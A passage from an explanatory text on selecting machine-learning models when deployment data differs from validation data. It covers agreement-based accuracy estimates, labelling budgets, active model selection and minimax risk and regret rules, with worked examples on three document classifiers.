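3. Convert every rate r to Φ⁻¹(r), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This makes the relationship closer to a straight line.
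4. Fit a line, deployment agreement = a × validation agreement + b, with one point for each pair.
5. If the points lie close to the line, put each model's converted validation accuracy into the same equation and convert the result back to a percentage.

With a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, for example, A's validation accuracy of 93.8% becomes an estimated 86.1% in deployment, and B's 93.1% becomes 85.0%. As long as a is positive, this calculation never changes the ranking. It can show that the validation ranking is broadly trustworthy, but it can't detect that B is more accurate than A in deployment.

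The second algorithm can change the ranking because it uses each model's own agreement with the others in deployment. For any pair, it sets

average deployment accuracy = deployment agreement + a × (average validation accuracy − validation agreement)

with all rates converted as in step 3. Each pair gives one equation, and the algorithm finds the accuracies that fit all the equations best, which takes at least three models. A model gets a higher estimate if it agrees with the others more than the line predicts. Shared mistakes can therefore mislead this algorithm too.

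On eight image shifts where the line held, the second algorithm's accuracy estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. On tissue images and wildlife photographs, where it didn't hold, they were off by about 5 points, compared with about 12 for thresholded confidence. The developer would have had some warning, because a straight line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement on the tissue images but more than 99% on satellite images. The two lines did not match for random forests and other models that are not neural networks.

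The method also needs models that differ enough from one another. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested it on foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data and then lightly retrained for one task. Retrained copies of one foundation model often agreed too much on shifted data, so the agreement line no longer matched the accuracy line. Starting each copy with a different random final layer fixed this, but changing the order or selection of the training data did not. On corrupted photographs, the estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 37% when only the data order varied.

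### When the line bends or reverses

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but has no real connection to the answer. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied datasets with such patterns, such as one in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. They trained 500 models on data with, for instance, 90% typical and 10% atypical images, then tested them on equal numbers of each. Accuracy on atypical images followed a curve when plotted against accuracy on typical ones. In some parts of the curve, models that were better on typical images were consistently worse on atypical ones.

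Suppose one model gets 95% of typical and 60% of atypical images right, and another gets 97% and 50%. The second is more accurate when 90% of the images are typical (92.3% vs. 91.5%), but the first is more accurate when half are (77.5% vs. 73.5%). Liang and colleagues found that agreement-based methods systematically overestimate accuracy when there are spurious correlations. One likely reason is that models that rely on the same shortcut still agree when it gives the wrong answer.

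Sanyal and colleagues showed that mislabelled training data can reverse the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. A network that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones, and it can do so using features that are irrelevant to the task. This may do little harm on data like the training set but a lot once those features shift. In one experiment, they trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the correct label, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 50%. Among networks that fitted all the training labels, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted images. The correlation was positive with clean labels. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that trained on the noisy labels without fitting them all, for example because training stopped early. A developer who suspects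 labelling errors should therefore check whether the candidates have memorised their training labels before relying on validation accuracy.

### Two large comparisons

The best evidence on how well label-free selection works overall comes from two studies of domain adaptation. Both used image classifiers from several years ago, so their exact figures may not apply to current models.

Musgrave and colleagues applied ten adaptation methods to 31 pairs of image collections and saved a million checkpoints, copies of a network from different stages of training. They tested how well each score ranked the checkpoints. Plain accuracy on the labelled source data ranked them best for six of the ten methods, cluster agreement for three and the nuclear norm for one. Deep Embedded Validation, which reweights the source results, was not the best for any method. Its scores can become extremely large when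 the weights barely vary, and a normalised version did better on two of the collections.

Even with the best score for each adaptation method, the chosen models were 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points less accurate than those chosen using the true target labels. Source accuracy was also less useful than its success suggested. On one large group of images, it ranked the unadapted network first, so a developer who followed it would have gained nothing from adapting. Other scores sometimes picked models that were worse than the unadapted network. On a task with altered handwritten digits, the unadapted network was 57.6% accurate. For one adaptation method, the checkpoints picked by cluster agreement averaged 24.8%, while the best available averaged 63.3%.

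Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 scores with six adaptation methods on 21 pairs of collections. They measured final accuracy on target images that neither the adaptation methods nor the scores had used. Some of the results were:

| Basis for selection | Average accuracy of chosen models | Rank correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
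| Deployment labels | 69.9% | – |
| Cluster agreement | 66.3% | 0.62 |
| Source accuracy | 65.6% | 0.50 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3% | 0.35 |
| Entropy | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5% | −0.15 |

Cluster agreement was the best of the 15, but it beat source accuracy by only 0.7 points and fell 3.6 points short of selection with deployment labels. The nuclear norm did worse here than in the later comparison by Deng and colleagues, possibly because of the candidates. Several adaptation methods train networks to make confident and varied predictions, and one maximises the nuclear norm directly, so a checkpoint can score well without being accurate. A score is probably more trustworthy if it wasn't used to train the candidates.

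Label-free methods can also rank deployment domains for a single model, which helps a developer decide where to check it first. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, used one model to predict another's mistakes on tweets from 15 US cities and reviews of 15 types of product. Predicting mistakes with language models gave more consistent rankings than measuring how much the text had changed. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed more between domains and when the predicted mistakes matched the real ones. If the same is true when ranking models, label-free scores will be weakest at separating the top few candidates, where developers most need help.

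### How many labels separate two models

Labels resolve the problem of the 320 disputed documents because they show whose answers are right. Suppose the filing rules haven't changed, so B is better by 2.4 points, and the developer labels n deployment documents chosen at random. The standard error of the estimated gap is

√[(share of disputed documents − gap²) / n] = √[(0.064 − 0.024²) / n]

or about 25 percentage points divided by √n. With 100 labels, B makes fewer errors than A in about 78% of samples, A makes fewer in about 12%, and they tie in the rest. The 95% margin of error shrinks to 2.4 points, the size of the gap, at about 420 labels. Even then, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. For an 80% chance of excluding it, the developer needs about 860 labels.

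Most of these labels contribute nothing to the comparison, because A and B give the same answer on 93.6% of documents. The developer needs no labels to find the documents where the models disagree, and can then label a random sample of those. About 27 labels on these documents are as informative as 420 on random ones, and 55 are as informative as 860. In a sample of 15, B would be right more often than A about 94% of the time. The developer can then calculate the overall gap between the models by multiplying the share of documents where they disagree by the difference in their success rates on those documents: 6.4% × (69% − 31%) is about 2.4 points.

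If the gap were half a point with the same number of disputes, random labelling would take about 9,800 labels to bring the margin of error down to the size of the gap. Choosing the wrong model would then add only half a point of risk, so that much labelling would rarely be worth the effort.

Choosing a model also takes fewer labels than guaranteeing its reliability on every class. For prediction sets with K classes, Han, Qu and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed for this guarantee grows in proportion to K log K / ε², where ε is the permitted error in each class's threshold. Halving ε takes four times as many labels.

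### Choosing which inputs to label

With hundreds of candidates, different pairs disagree on different inputs, and it is harder to see which labels would be most useful. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, offer a method called CODA, which starts from the candidates' consensus and corrects it with labels:

1. Add up the candidates' probabilities for each input and treat the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
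2. Compare each model's predictions with the provisional labels to get a rough confusion matrix. Blend this with a standard starting guess, so that the consensus doesn't count for too much.
3. Use the uncertainty in these matrices to calculate the probability that each model is the most accurate.
4. For every unlabelled input, estimate how much its label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best.
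5. Ask a person to label the input with the largest expected reduction, update the matrices, and return to step 3.

The quantity in step 4 is the expected information gain,

gain from x = H(now) − Σ_c P(class c | x) × H(after learning that x belongs to class c)

where H is the entropy of the probabilities from step 3. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of being best, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If labelling a disputed document would shift the odds to 60 / 40 in favour of whichever model was right, the entropy would fall to 0.971 and the gain would be 0.029 bits. A document on which the models agree and have similar records would bring almost no gain.

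Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. On 18 tasks, CODA had the lowest cumulative regret, which is the sum of the selection regret after each of the first 100 labels. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and more than 80% of the time it needed fewer than 100. The researchers report that it reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by about 70% or more compared with the previous leading method. Before receiving any labels, its consensus step matched or beat earlier label-free methods on 20 tasks.

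CODA's cumulative regret was about six times that of random labelling on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and more than twice as high on a test for toxic comments. In both tasks, one class was much more common than the other, and some models strongly favoured one class. CODA assumed that the classes were more balanced than they were. On the grammar task, it ended up choosing a model that always gave the same answer. On the toxicity task, it initially underrated the most accurate model, which was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. Accuracy is also a limited goal here, since a developer who cares about the rare class might not want that model.

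### Combining labelled and unlabelled cases

A developer can also use unlabelled cases to improve the estimates from a small random sample of labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture model, which treats the candidates' scores as coming from overlapping groups, one for each true class. The method fits these groups by expectation-maximisation, using all the candidates' scores for each case and re-estimating both the typical scores within each class and the share of cases in each class. Cases with real labels keep them throughout. The method then calculates each candidate's accuracy, treating the estimated class probabilities as uncertain labels.

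The researchers tested this with 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, on tasks that included hospital records, toxic comments and news articles. On average, the errors in the performance estimates were 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone and 2.4 times smaller than with the next best method. These results are for estimating each model's performance, and a more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better choice of model.

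Their theoretical analysis of a simplified version helps explain why so few labels can be enough. The unlabelled cases show where the groups lie, so labels are needed only to match each group to a class. The more accurate the candidates are, the further apart the groups lie and the better this works. The method can fail if the groups in the scores don't correspond to the true classes, for instance when most of the candidates make the same systematic mistake.

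The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so old validation labels are unsuitable if the deployment inputs have changed. Labels collected with CODA are also unsuitable, because CODA picks cases that are unusually useful for distinguishing the candidates. A developer who wants both a quick choice and a sound estimate of the chosen model's risk should set aside some of the labelling budget for a random sample.

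## Choosing for the worst plausible deployment

Sometimes a developer can list the domains that might appear in deployment but knows little about how common each will be. The error rates within each domain still narrow the choice, but the developer has to decide which risk to guard against. A model with few errors on average may do badly if deployment consists mostly of the domains where it is weakest, and choosing a model that avoids this risk may mean accepting mediocre performance in the more likely mixes.

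### Three decision rules

Decision theorists agree on a starting point, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026): reject any option that is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every case and better in some. None of the three document classifiers is dominated. The table gives their error rates and their selection regrets, in percentage points, if all of deployment came from one domain:

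| Domain | Error, A | Error, B | Error, C | Regret, A | Regret, B | Regret, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short English texts | 4 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Long documents | 20 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-English texts | 10 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Largest | 20 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The expected-risk rule needs a prior over the possible deployment mixes. If m_d is the share of domain d and r_d is a model's error rate there, then

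expected risk = E[Σ m_d r_d] = Σ E[m_d] r_d

Because the error rates are constants, the expected risk depends only on the mean mix. Suppose the developer thinks the mix is equally likely to be 80 / 10 / 10 or all long documents. The mean mix is 40 / 55 / 5, and the expected risks are about 13% for A, 10% for B and 12% for C. A has a lower risk than B in one scenario and C does in the other, but B has the lowest expected risk because it is never more than a percentage point behind.

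Under minimax risk, the developer finds each model's risk in its own worst mix and chooses the model for which this is lowest. A model's risk is a weighted average of its error rates, so its worst mix puts all the weight on the domain where its error rate is highest. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about training for the worst group. The worst-case risks are 20%, 13% and 12%, so the developer chooses C.

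Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the model with the smallest worst-case regret. A model's regret is the largest difference found by subtracting each candidate's risk from its own. Each difference is a weighted average across domains, so the largest possible regret also occurs in a single domain. The worst-case regrets are 8, 2 and 8 points, so the developer chooses B.

### The case for each rule

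Minimising expected risk suits a developer who has some evidence about the mix, especially one who launches many products, because good and bad luck tend to average out across them. It also minimises expected regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that regret is measured from the best achievable result, which doesn't depend on the developer's choice, so subtracting it can't change the ranking.

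The weakness of this approach is that a developer with little evidence may be making up the prior. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes a compromise, which is to minimise the highest expected loss across several priors. This is easy to calculate here because each model's expected risk depends only on the mean mix. If non-English texts are 10% of deployment and the expected share of long documents is between 10% and 30%, the highest expected risks are 9.4% for A, 8.3% for B and 11.9% for C.

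Minimax risk makes most sense when the absolute error rate matters. If a contract promises at most 12.5% errors on every type of document, only C complies. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician Abraham Wald defended the rule as reasonable when nobody knows the prior. Fairness is another argument for it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) connects worst-case evaluation to John Rawls's principle of maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. If the domains correspond to groups of people, such as speakers of different languages, fewer errors for one group may not make up for more errors for another. The rule also suits deployments that face attackers, who look for the inputs that a model handles worst.

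*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls this kind of rule "intentionally ultra-conservative". In the example, choosing C over B lowers the worst-case error rate by one point but raises the error rate in the validation mix by five. The evidence that C has the better worst case is also weak, since C made 12 errors on the 100 long documents and B made 13.

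Minimax regret is attractive when the developer has no credible prior and must release one of the candidates. The developer can control how far the chosen model falls short of the best candidate, but not how hard the deployment inputs are. B is at most 2 points worse than the best candidate in any mix, while A and C can each be 8 points worse. The choice is also more robust, since B would have to make seven more errors on long documents before its worst-case regret reached 8. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that the two minimax rules agree when the best achievable result is the same in every case. Here they can disagree, because the best error rate is 4% on short texts and 12% on long documents.

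Developers can also use regret to judge a selection procedure. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction* defines a procedure's regret as the probability of choosing the worse model times how much worse that model is. In the earlier labelling example, B was 2.4 points better than A. A developer who used 100 random labels and broke ties with a coin toss would wrongly choose A about 17% of the time, for an expected regret of about 0.4 points.

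### Noisy domains and weak candidates

In some domains every model does badly, because the answers are partly random or the labels are unreliable. Minimax risk concentrates on such domains even if the candidates barely differ there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show this with two guesses at an average, 0.3 and 0.6, and two populations. In one population every value is 0.1. In the other, each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5. The expected squared errors are:

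| Population | Guess of 0.3 | Guess of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Under minimax risk, the better guess is 0.6, because its worst error is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the guess of 0.3. But 0.25 of each error in the second population is noise that no guess could remove. Under minimax regret, the better guess is 0.3, because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6. The guess of 0.3 is within 0.2 of both true averages.

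The document classifiers would have the same problem if unreadable scans became a fourth domain. Suppose A gets 49% of the scans wrong, B 50% and C 51%. Scans are now the worst domain for every model, so minimax risk selects A for its one-point lead there, regardless of its 20% error rate on long documents. The largest regrets are still 8, 2 and 8, so minimax regret still selects B.

However, regret depends on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds model D, a specialist with an error rate of 4% on long documents and 50% on everything else. D would be a poor choice for mixed traffic, but it lowers the best error rate on long documents from 12% to 4%. The largest regrets become 16 for A, 9 for B, 8 for C and 46 for D, so the minimax-regret choice changes from B to C.

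Agarwal and Zhang give a similar example with three models and two distributions. The first model has a risk of 0 on the first distribution and 1 on the second. Because of that 0, minimax regret selects the second model, with risks of 0.5 and 0.9, over the third, whose risk is slightly over 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.4 on the second. Minimax risk selects the third model, which they consider arguably right.

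Decision theorists describe this as a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and some reject minimax regret because of it. *Econometrics For Decision Making* disagrees, citing Amartya Sen's argument that such axioms alone are not a sound basis for judging a decision rule. Developers can avoid much of the problem if, before calculating regrets, they remove any model they would never release.

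### Uncertainty sets

Both minimax rules have so far allowed every possible mix, including one made up entirely of long documents. A developer who finds such a mix far-fetched can shrink the uncertainty set, which is the set of deployment distributions they want to be protected against.

When the domains are named, the simplest approach is to give each domain's share a range. Suppose long documents will make up 5–30% of deployment and non-English texts 5–20%. The highest possible risks are then 10.0% for A, 8.5% for B and 12.0% for C, and the largest regrets are 1.5, 1.4 and 6.9 points. Both rules choose B, but its largest regret is only about 0.1 points lower than A's.

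Another option is to protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the validation data. This is the same as allowing any distribution in which no kind of input becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was in validation. Li and colleagues calculate the worst-case risk over this set as

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[(r(Z) − η)₊] }

where Z stands for the attributes that define subpopulations, r(Z) is the model's risk on inputs with those attributes, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The best η is the level of risk that a share α of the inputs exceeds. The result is simply the average risk over the worst α of the data, which finance researchers call conditional value at risk. If α is 0.2 and domains define the subpopulations, the worst fifth for A consists of the long documents and the non-English texts, with an average error rate of 15%.

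A third type of set contains all distributions within a certain statistical distance of the source distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study several distances of this kind, called divergences. For the chi-squared divergence, the average of ½(w − 1)² can be at most ρ, where w is the importance weight, and

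worst-case risk = min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √E[(r(Z) − η)₊²] }

Duchi and Namkoong apply this to the loss on individual examples, while the version here uses the risk for each set of attributes. Squaring puts extra emphasis on the worst groups. The average squared weight is at most 1 + 2ρ, so the set contains every mix that leaves an effective sample size of at least n/(1 + 2ρ). The 40 / 40 / 20 mix, which reduces 1,000 cases to about 455, is included once ρ reaches 0.6.

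Sets of this kind only reweight the validation data, so they give no protection against spreadsheets if the validation set has none. Wasserstein balls, which measure how far inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into another, can include new kinds of input, but Duchi and Namkoong note that they are harder to compute with. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) combines them with regret for decisions whose loss is a weighted sum. The worst-case expected regret is then the expected regret under the developer's best guess, plus the radius of the ball times the distance from the decision to the furthest alternative. As the radius grows, the best decision moves towards the centre of the options. B is the central option here because no other model differs from it by more than 7 points in any domain, while A and C differ from each other by 8.

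The choice of attributes matters as much as the type of set. If a subpopulation can be any collection of individual cases, the worst fifth of A's validation results includes all 62 of its errors, so its worst-case error rate is 62/200, or 31%. The rates for B and C are 34.5% and 59.5%. When every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, this calculation always ranks models by their ordinary error rates, apart from ties at 100%. It adds information only if the subpopulations are defined by something other than the errors themselves.

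### How large the set should be

With subpopulations defined by domain, the worst-case risks are:

| Smallest protected share α | A | B | C | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (validation mix only) | 6.2% | 6.9% | 11.9% | A |
| 0.8 | 6.8% | 7.1% | 12.0% | A |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.0% | B |
| 0.2 | 15.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% | B |
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 13.0% | 12.0% | C |

A has the lowest worst-case risk for α above 0.65, B between 0.125 and 0.65, and C below 0.125. A developer who chose α after seeing the results could therefore justify any of the three models, so it is best to choose it beforehand. The chi-squared set has the same weakness, since A has the lowest worst-case risk for ρ below about 0.03, B up to 2.9 and C beyond that. Minimax regret is somewhat less sensitive, since over the same α sets it leads to A above 0.325, B below, and never C.

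The value of α doesn't have to be exact. To justify B under minimax risk, the developer only has to argue that some domain could become at least 1.54 times as common as in validation, and that none will become more than 8 times as common. Earlier launches can provide evidence for both claims. If long documents once rose from 10% of the validation set to 30% of deployment, an α of one third would have covered the change, and B has the lowest worst-case risk at that value. B also has the lowest worst-case risk at an α of one sixth, which allows a domain to become up to six times as common.

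Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the smallest group the developer wants to protect. In a dataset of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, they considered people aged 50 or over in each racial category. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they used an α of 5%. This protects all groups of that size, including ones nobody had identified in advance.

They also propose starting from the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest α for which the model stays within it. If the limit is 10% errors, B is acceptable for every subpopulation larger than 22.5% of the data and A for those larger than 36.7%, while C fails even on the full validation set. If the limit is 12.5%, C is acceptable for all subpopulations, B for those larger than 11.1% and A for those larger than 25.9%. The choice now depends on the limit, which a developer can usually defend more easily than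 α because it comes from what users need.

Sometimes the size of the set is a training setting that the developer can choose by validation. Duchi and Namkoong split their data into five equal groups by the value of the outcome and chose the setting with the lowest loss on the worst group. They also tried tuning on a small extra dataset from a group known to do worse than average. In simulations, both approaches worked well for the worst groups but moderately reduced average performance. The best value can vary greatly between methods. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) used worst-group validation accuracy to choose a setting between 0 and 1 for three robust training methods and selected 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5.

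### Estimating the worst subpopulation

With three domains, the developer can just read the error rates from a table. With many attributes, such as length, language, date and customer type, most combinations have only a few validation cases, and the highest observed error rates will mostly reflect bad luck. Li and colleagues handle this in two stages, first predicting where a model does badly and then checking the predictions on fresh data:

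1. Split the validation data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the rest, train a predictor of the candidate's loss from the attributes Z. Find the threshold that a share α of the predictions exceed.
3. On the part set aside, calculate the average predicted loss over the worst share α.
4. Take the cases there whose predictions exceed the threshold, and add the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.
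5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

After the correction in step 4, the estimate is roughly the model's actual average loss on the cases with the highest predicted loss. If the predictions for those cases average 14% but the model gets 16% of them wrong, the estimate is about 16%. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the predictor improves more slowly. But if the predictor misses the cases where the loss is really highest, the estimate will tend to be too low.

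The method was tested on two selection problems. One was choosing among four models for predicting the right warfarin dose, using records of 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as the more complicated models, both on average and for the worst 5% of patients, so a developer had no reason to give up its simplicity. But all four models did much worse for those patients, with losses up to six times the average.

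The other problem was to identify land use in satellite images. The candidates were three networks pretrained on ImageNet and a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million images with captions. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case losses on images taken up to 2013, with subpopulations defined by metadata such as location and cloud cover, and then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018:

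| Model | Average validation loss | Validation accuracy | Later accuracy | Later accuracy, Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

A developer who chose by average validation loss would have picked the DenseNet with invariant training, which was the least accurate model on the later images. CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss on the old images, by a margin that grew as α shrank, and was the most accurate on the later ones. Choosing by worst-case loss would therefore have avoided a regret of 5 percentage points. However, this is one comparison of four models, and the researchers included CLIP because earlier work had suggested it was robust.

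### Selecting by the worst group

Most experiments on worst-case selection use worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy in any group. The groups usually combine a class with another attribute, such as men with blond hair in a collection of celebrity photographs. Choosing the model with the highest worst-group accuracy applies the minimax risk criterion to named groups. The largest study, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers 20 training methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models.

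In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used different criteria to decide when to stop training, without any group labels. They then measured how many points of worst-group accuracy each criterion lost compared with the best stopping point. The average is over six datasets, three of which the table also lists separately:

| Criterion | Celebrity photographs | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Cats and dogs | Average |
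| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class, so computing it requires only the ordinary labels. It probably works well because many of these datasets have a rare class, and a model can do badly on that class and still have high overall accuracy. Where the classes were more balanced, as with cats and dogs, overall accuracy did nearly as well. Worst-class accuracy can miss poor performance on a group within a class, which may explain the larger loss on the celebrity photographs.

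Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that their predictions of certain classes were wrong more often. Yang and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. A developer who cares about false alarms should include them in the loss before applying any worst-case rule.

Selection can't help if every candidate does badly on the group in question. In this study, robust training methods improved worst-group accuracy when a shortcut or a rare class caused the errors. They helped little when certain attributes were rare and made things worse when attributes in the test data were absent from training.

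Evidence from medicine is less favourable. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used records from three databases, the largest covering 212,140 patients, to predict deaths, long hospital stays and readmissions. It compared ordinary training and selection with separate models for each patient group, balanced sampling, selection by worst-group performance and training for the worst group. None of the alternatives consistently improved results overall, for the worst group or for each group separately.

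In one set of predictions of hospital deaths, choosing models by their worst-group AUC, a measure of how well they rank patients by risk, raised the overall AUC by about 0.007. But it did not improve the worst-group AUC, and it made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a poorly served group may require more data or less noisy measurements. Their groups were defined by age, sex and race or ethnicity, while many of the datasets in *Change is Hard* contain strong shortcuts or very rare classes. Worst-group selection probably helps more when the candidate models differ sharply in how they handle a group.

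Public benchmarks can't easily settle which robust method to use, because they disagree. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) points out that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, an image benchmark where the backgrounds behind birds can mislead, was the second worst on another, NICO++. Bell and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a task's difficulty comes from a shortcut by training one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups. The measure is the logarithm of how many times more probable the correct answers in the worst group are under the reweighted model than under the normal one. It is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so shortcuts are a major problem in Waterbirds but not in NICO++. They advise developers to calculate this value for their own data and trust the benchmark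 with the closest one.

Worst-group accuracy is also a noisy criterion for choosing a model. If a model's true error rate is 10% in each of 20 groups and the developer tests 50 cases per group, the worst observed error rate will typically be about 18%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that as the number of groups grew, choosing by average accuracy on the three worst groups led to better worst-group accuracy in the final test than choosing by accuracy on the single worst group. In one setting with many groups, even ordinary accuracy was a slightly better criterion than worst-group accuracy.

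Repeatedly using the same validation data to find and fix the worst group adds to the problem by overfitting to that data. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) reduces this overfitting in training by adding random noise to each comparison. Its objective is closer to minimax regret than to minimax risk, because it compares a model's loss in each group with the best achievable loss in that group.

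### Selection without group labels

Validation cases often have no labels showing which group they belong to. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) argues that selecting for the worst group then requires a justified substitute for the labels. In one of its experiments, with five training runs, a rule chose a training setting without group labels. Compared with a matched continuation of training, this raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points (confidence interval 3.7 to 21.6).

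A common substitute is difficulty. If a model relies on a shortcut, it will get most cases wrong where the shortcut fails, so its errors help to identify the neglected group. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work. Suppose that the background matches the type of bird in 95% of photographs, and that a model's prediction follows the background 98% of the time. The mismatched photographs are 5% of the data, but they make up

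(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 72%

of the errors. Their method repeatedly splits the training data into easy and hard cases and trains part of the network to recognise each kind. This lets it assign new cases to groups. They use the lowest validation accuracy in any of these inferred groups to decide when to stop splitting, and report that it closely tracked true worst-group accuracy on their five benchmarks.

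However, the inferred groups were imperfect. The hard branches contained 82% of the land birds photographed over water but only 47% of one neglected group of skin images. Difficulty is also a poor guide when cases are hard for reasons other than neglect. For example, unreadable scans would look like a neglected group, even though no available model could do much better on them.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses group labels in validation but not in training. It retrains the last layer of each saved version of a network on balanced data before comparing worst-group accuracy, because a version that scores poorly before retraining may have learned better features. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. A developer who plans to adjust the chosen model before release should likewise compare the candidates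 after adjusting them.

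## Testing on whole domains held out of training

Choosing for the worst case requires a list of the domains that deployment might contain. A developer who can't write such a list can still test how their selection method handles an unfamiliar domain. They hold out one of their own domains, choose a model using the others, and check how well it does on the held-out one. Repeating this for each domain shows how much performance the method tends to lose on a new domain.

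### A rehearsal with three domains

Suppose the developer of the document classifiers hides the long documents and picks the model with the fewest errors on the other 900 validation cases. A gets 4.7% of those wrong and B gets 6.2%, so the developer picks A. On the long documents, A's error rate is 20% and C's is 12%, so the selection regret is 8 percentage points. The table shows the model that each of three rules picks, with its regret on the hidden domain in brackets:

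| Hidden domain | Fewest errors on remaining cases | Lowest average across remaining domains | Lowest worst-domain error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short English texts | B (2) | B (2) | C (8) |
| Long documents | A (8) | A (8) or B (1) | B (1) |
| Non-English texts | A (2) | B (0) | C (3) |
| Average regret | 4.0 | 3.3 or 1.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging across domains looks best, but the size of its lead depends on a tie between models A and B. When the long documents are held out, both average 7% error, and one more error on a non-English text would decide between them. That error could raise the rule's average regret from 1.0 to 3.3. The developer has 1,000 validation cases but only three domains to hold out, so this test has a sample size of three.

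### Hiding a domain from training as well

So far the developer has hidden domains only when choosing between the classifiers, not when training them. If the classifiers trained on long documents, they probably do better on those than they would on an unfamiliar kind of document. B may owe its lead over A on long documents to that training. If both were retrained without long documents, A might get 21% of them wrong and B 24%.

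A developer can hold a domain out of training temporarily or permanently. With a held-out training domain, the developer trains test copies of each candidate without the domain, then includes it when training the final version. This tests a recipe (the architecture, training method and settings) rather than a finished model. With a held-out selection domain, the developer never trains on the domain and uses it only to compare finished models. This requires no retraining, but the final model never learns from the reserved data.

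The full rehearsal for a set of recipes is:

1. Hide one domain, which will stand in for deployment.
2. Leave out each remaining domain in turn, train every recipe on the rest, and measure its error on the domain left out.
3. Pick the recipe with the lowest average error in step 2.
4. Train every recipe on all the domains except the hidden one, test them on the hidden one, and calculate the picked recipe's regret.
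5. Repeat with each domain hidden in turn, and average the regrets.
6. To make the real choice, apply steps 2 and 3 to all the domains, then train the winner on everything.

Many of these training runs are used in more than one step. With K domains, the rehearsal takes K(K + 1)/2 runs per recipe, or ten for four domains, plus one final run for the winning recipe.

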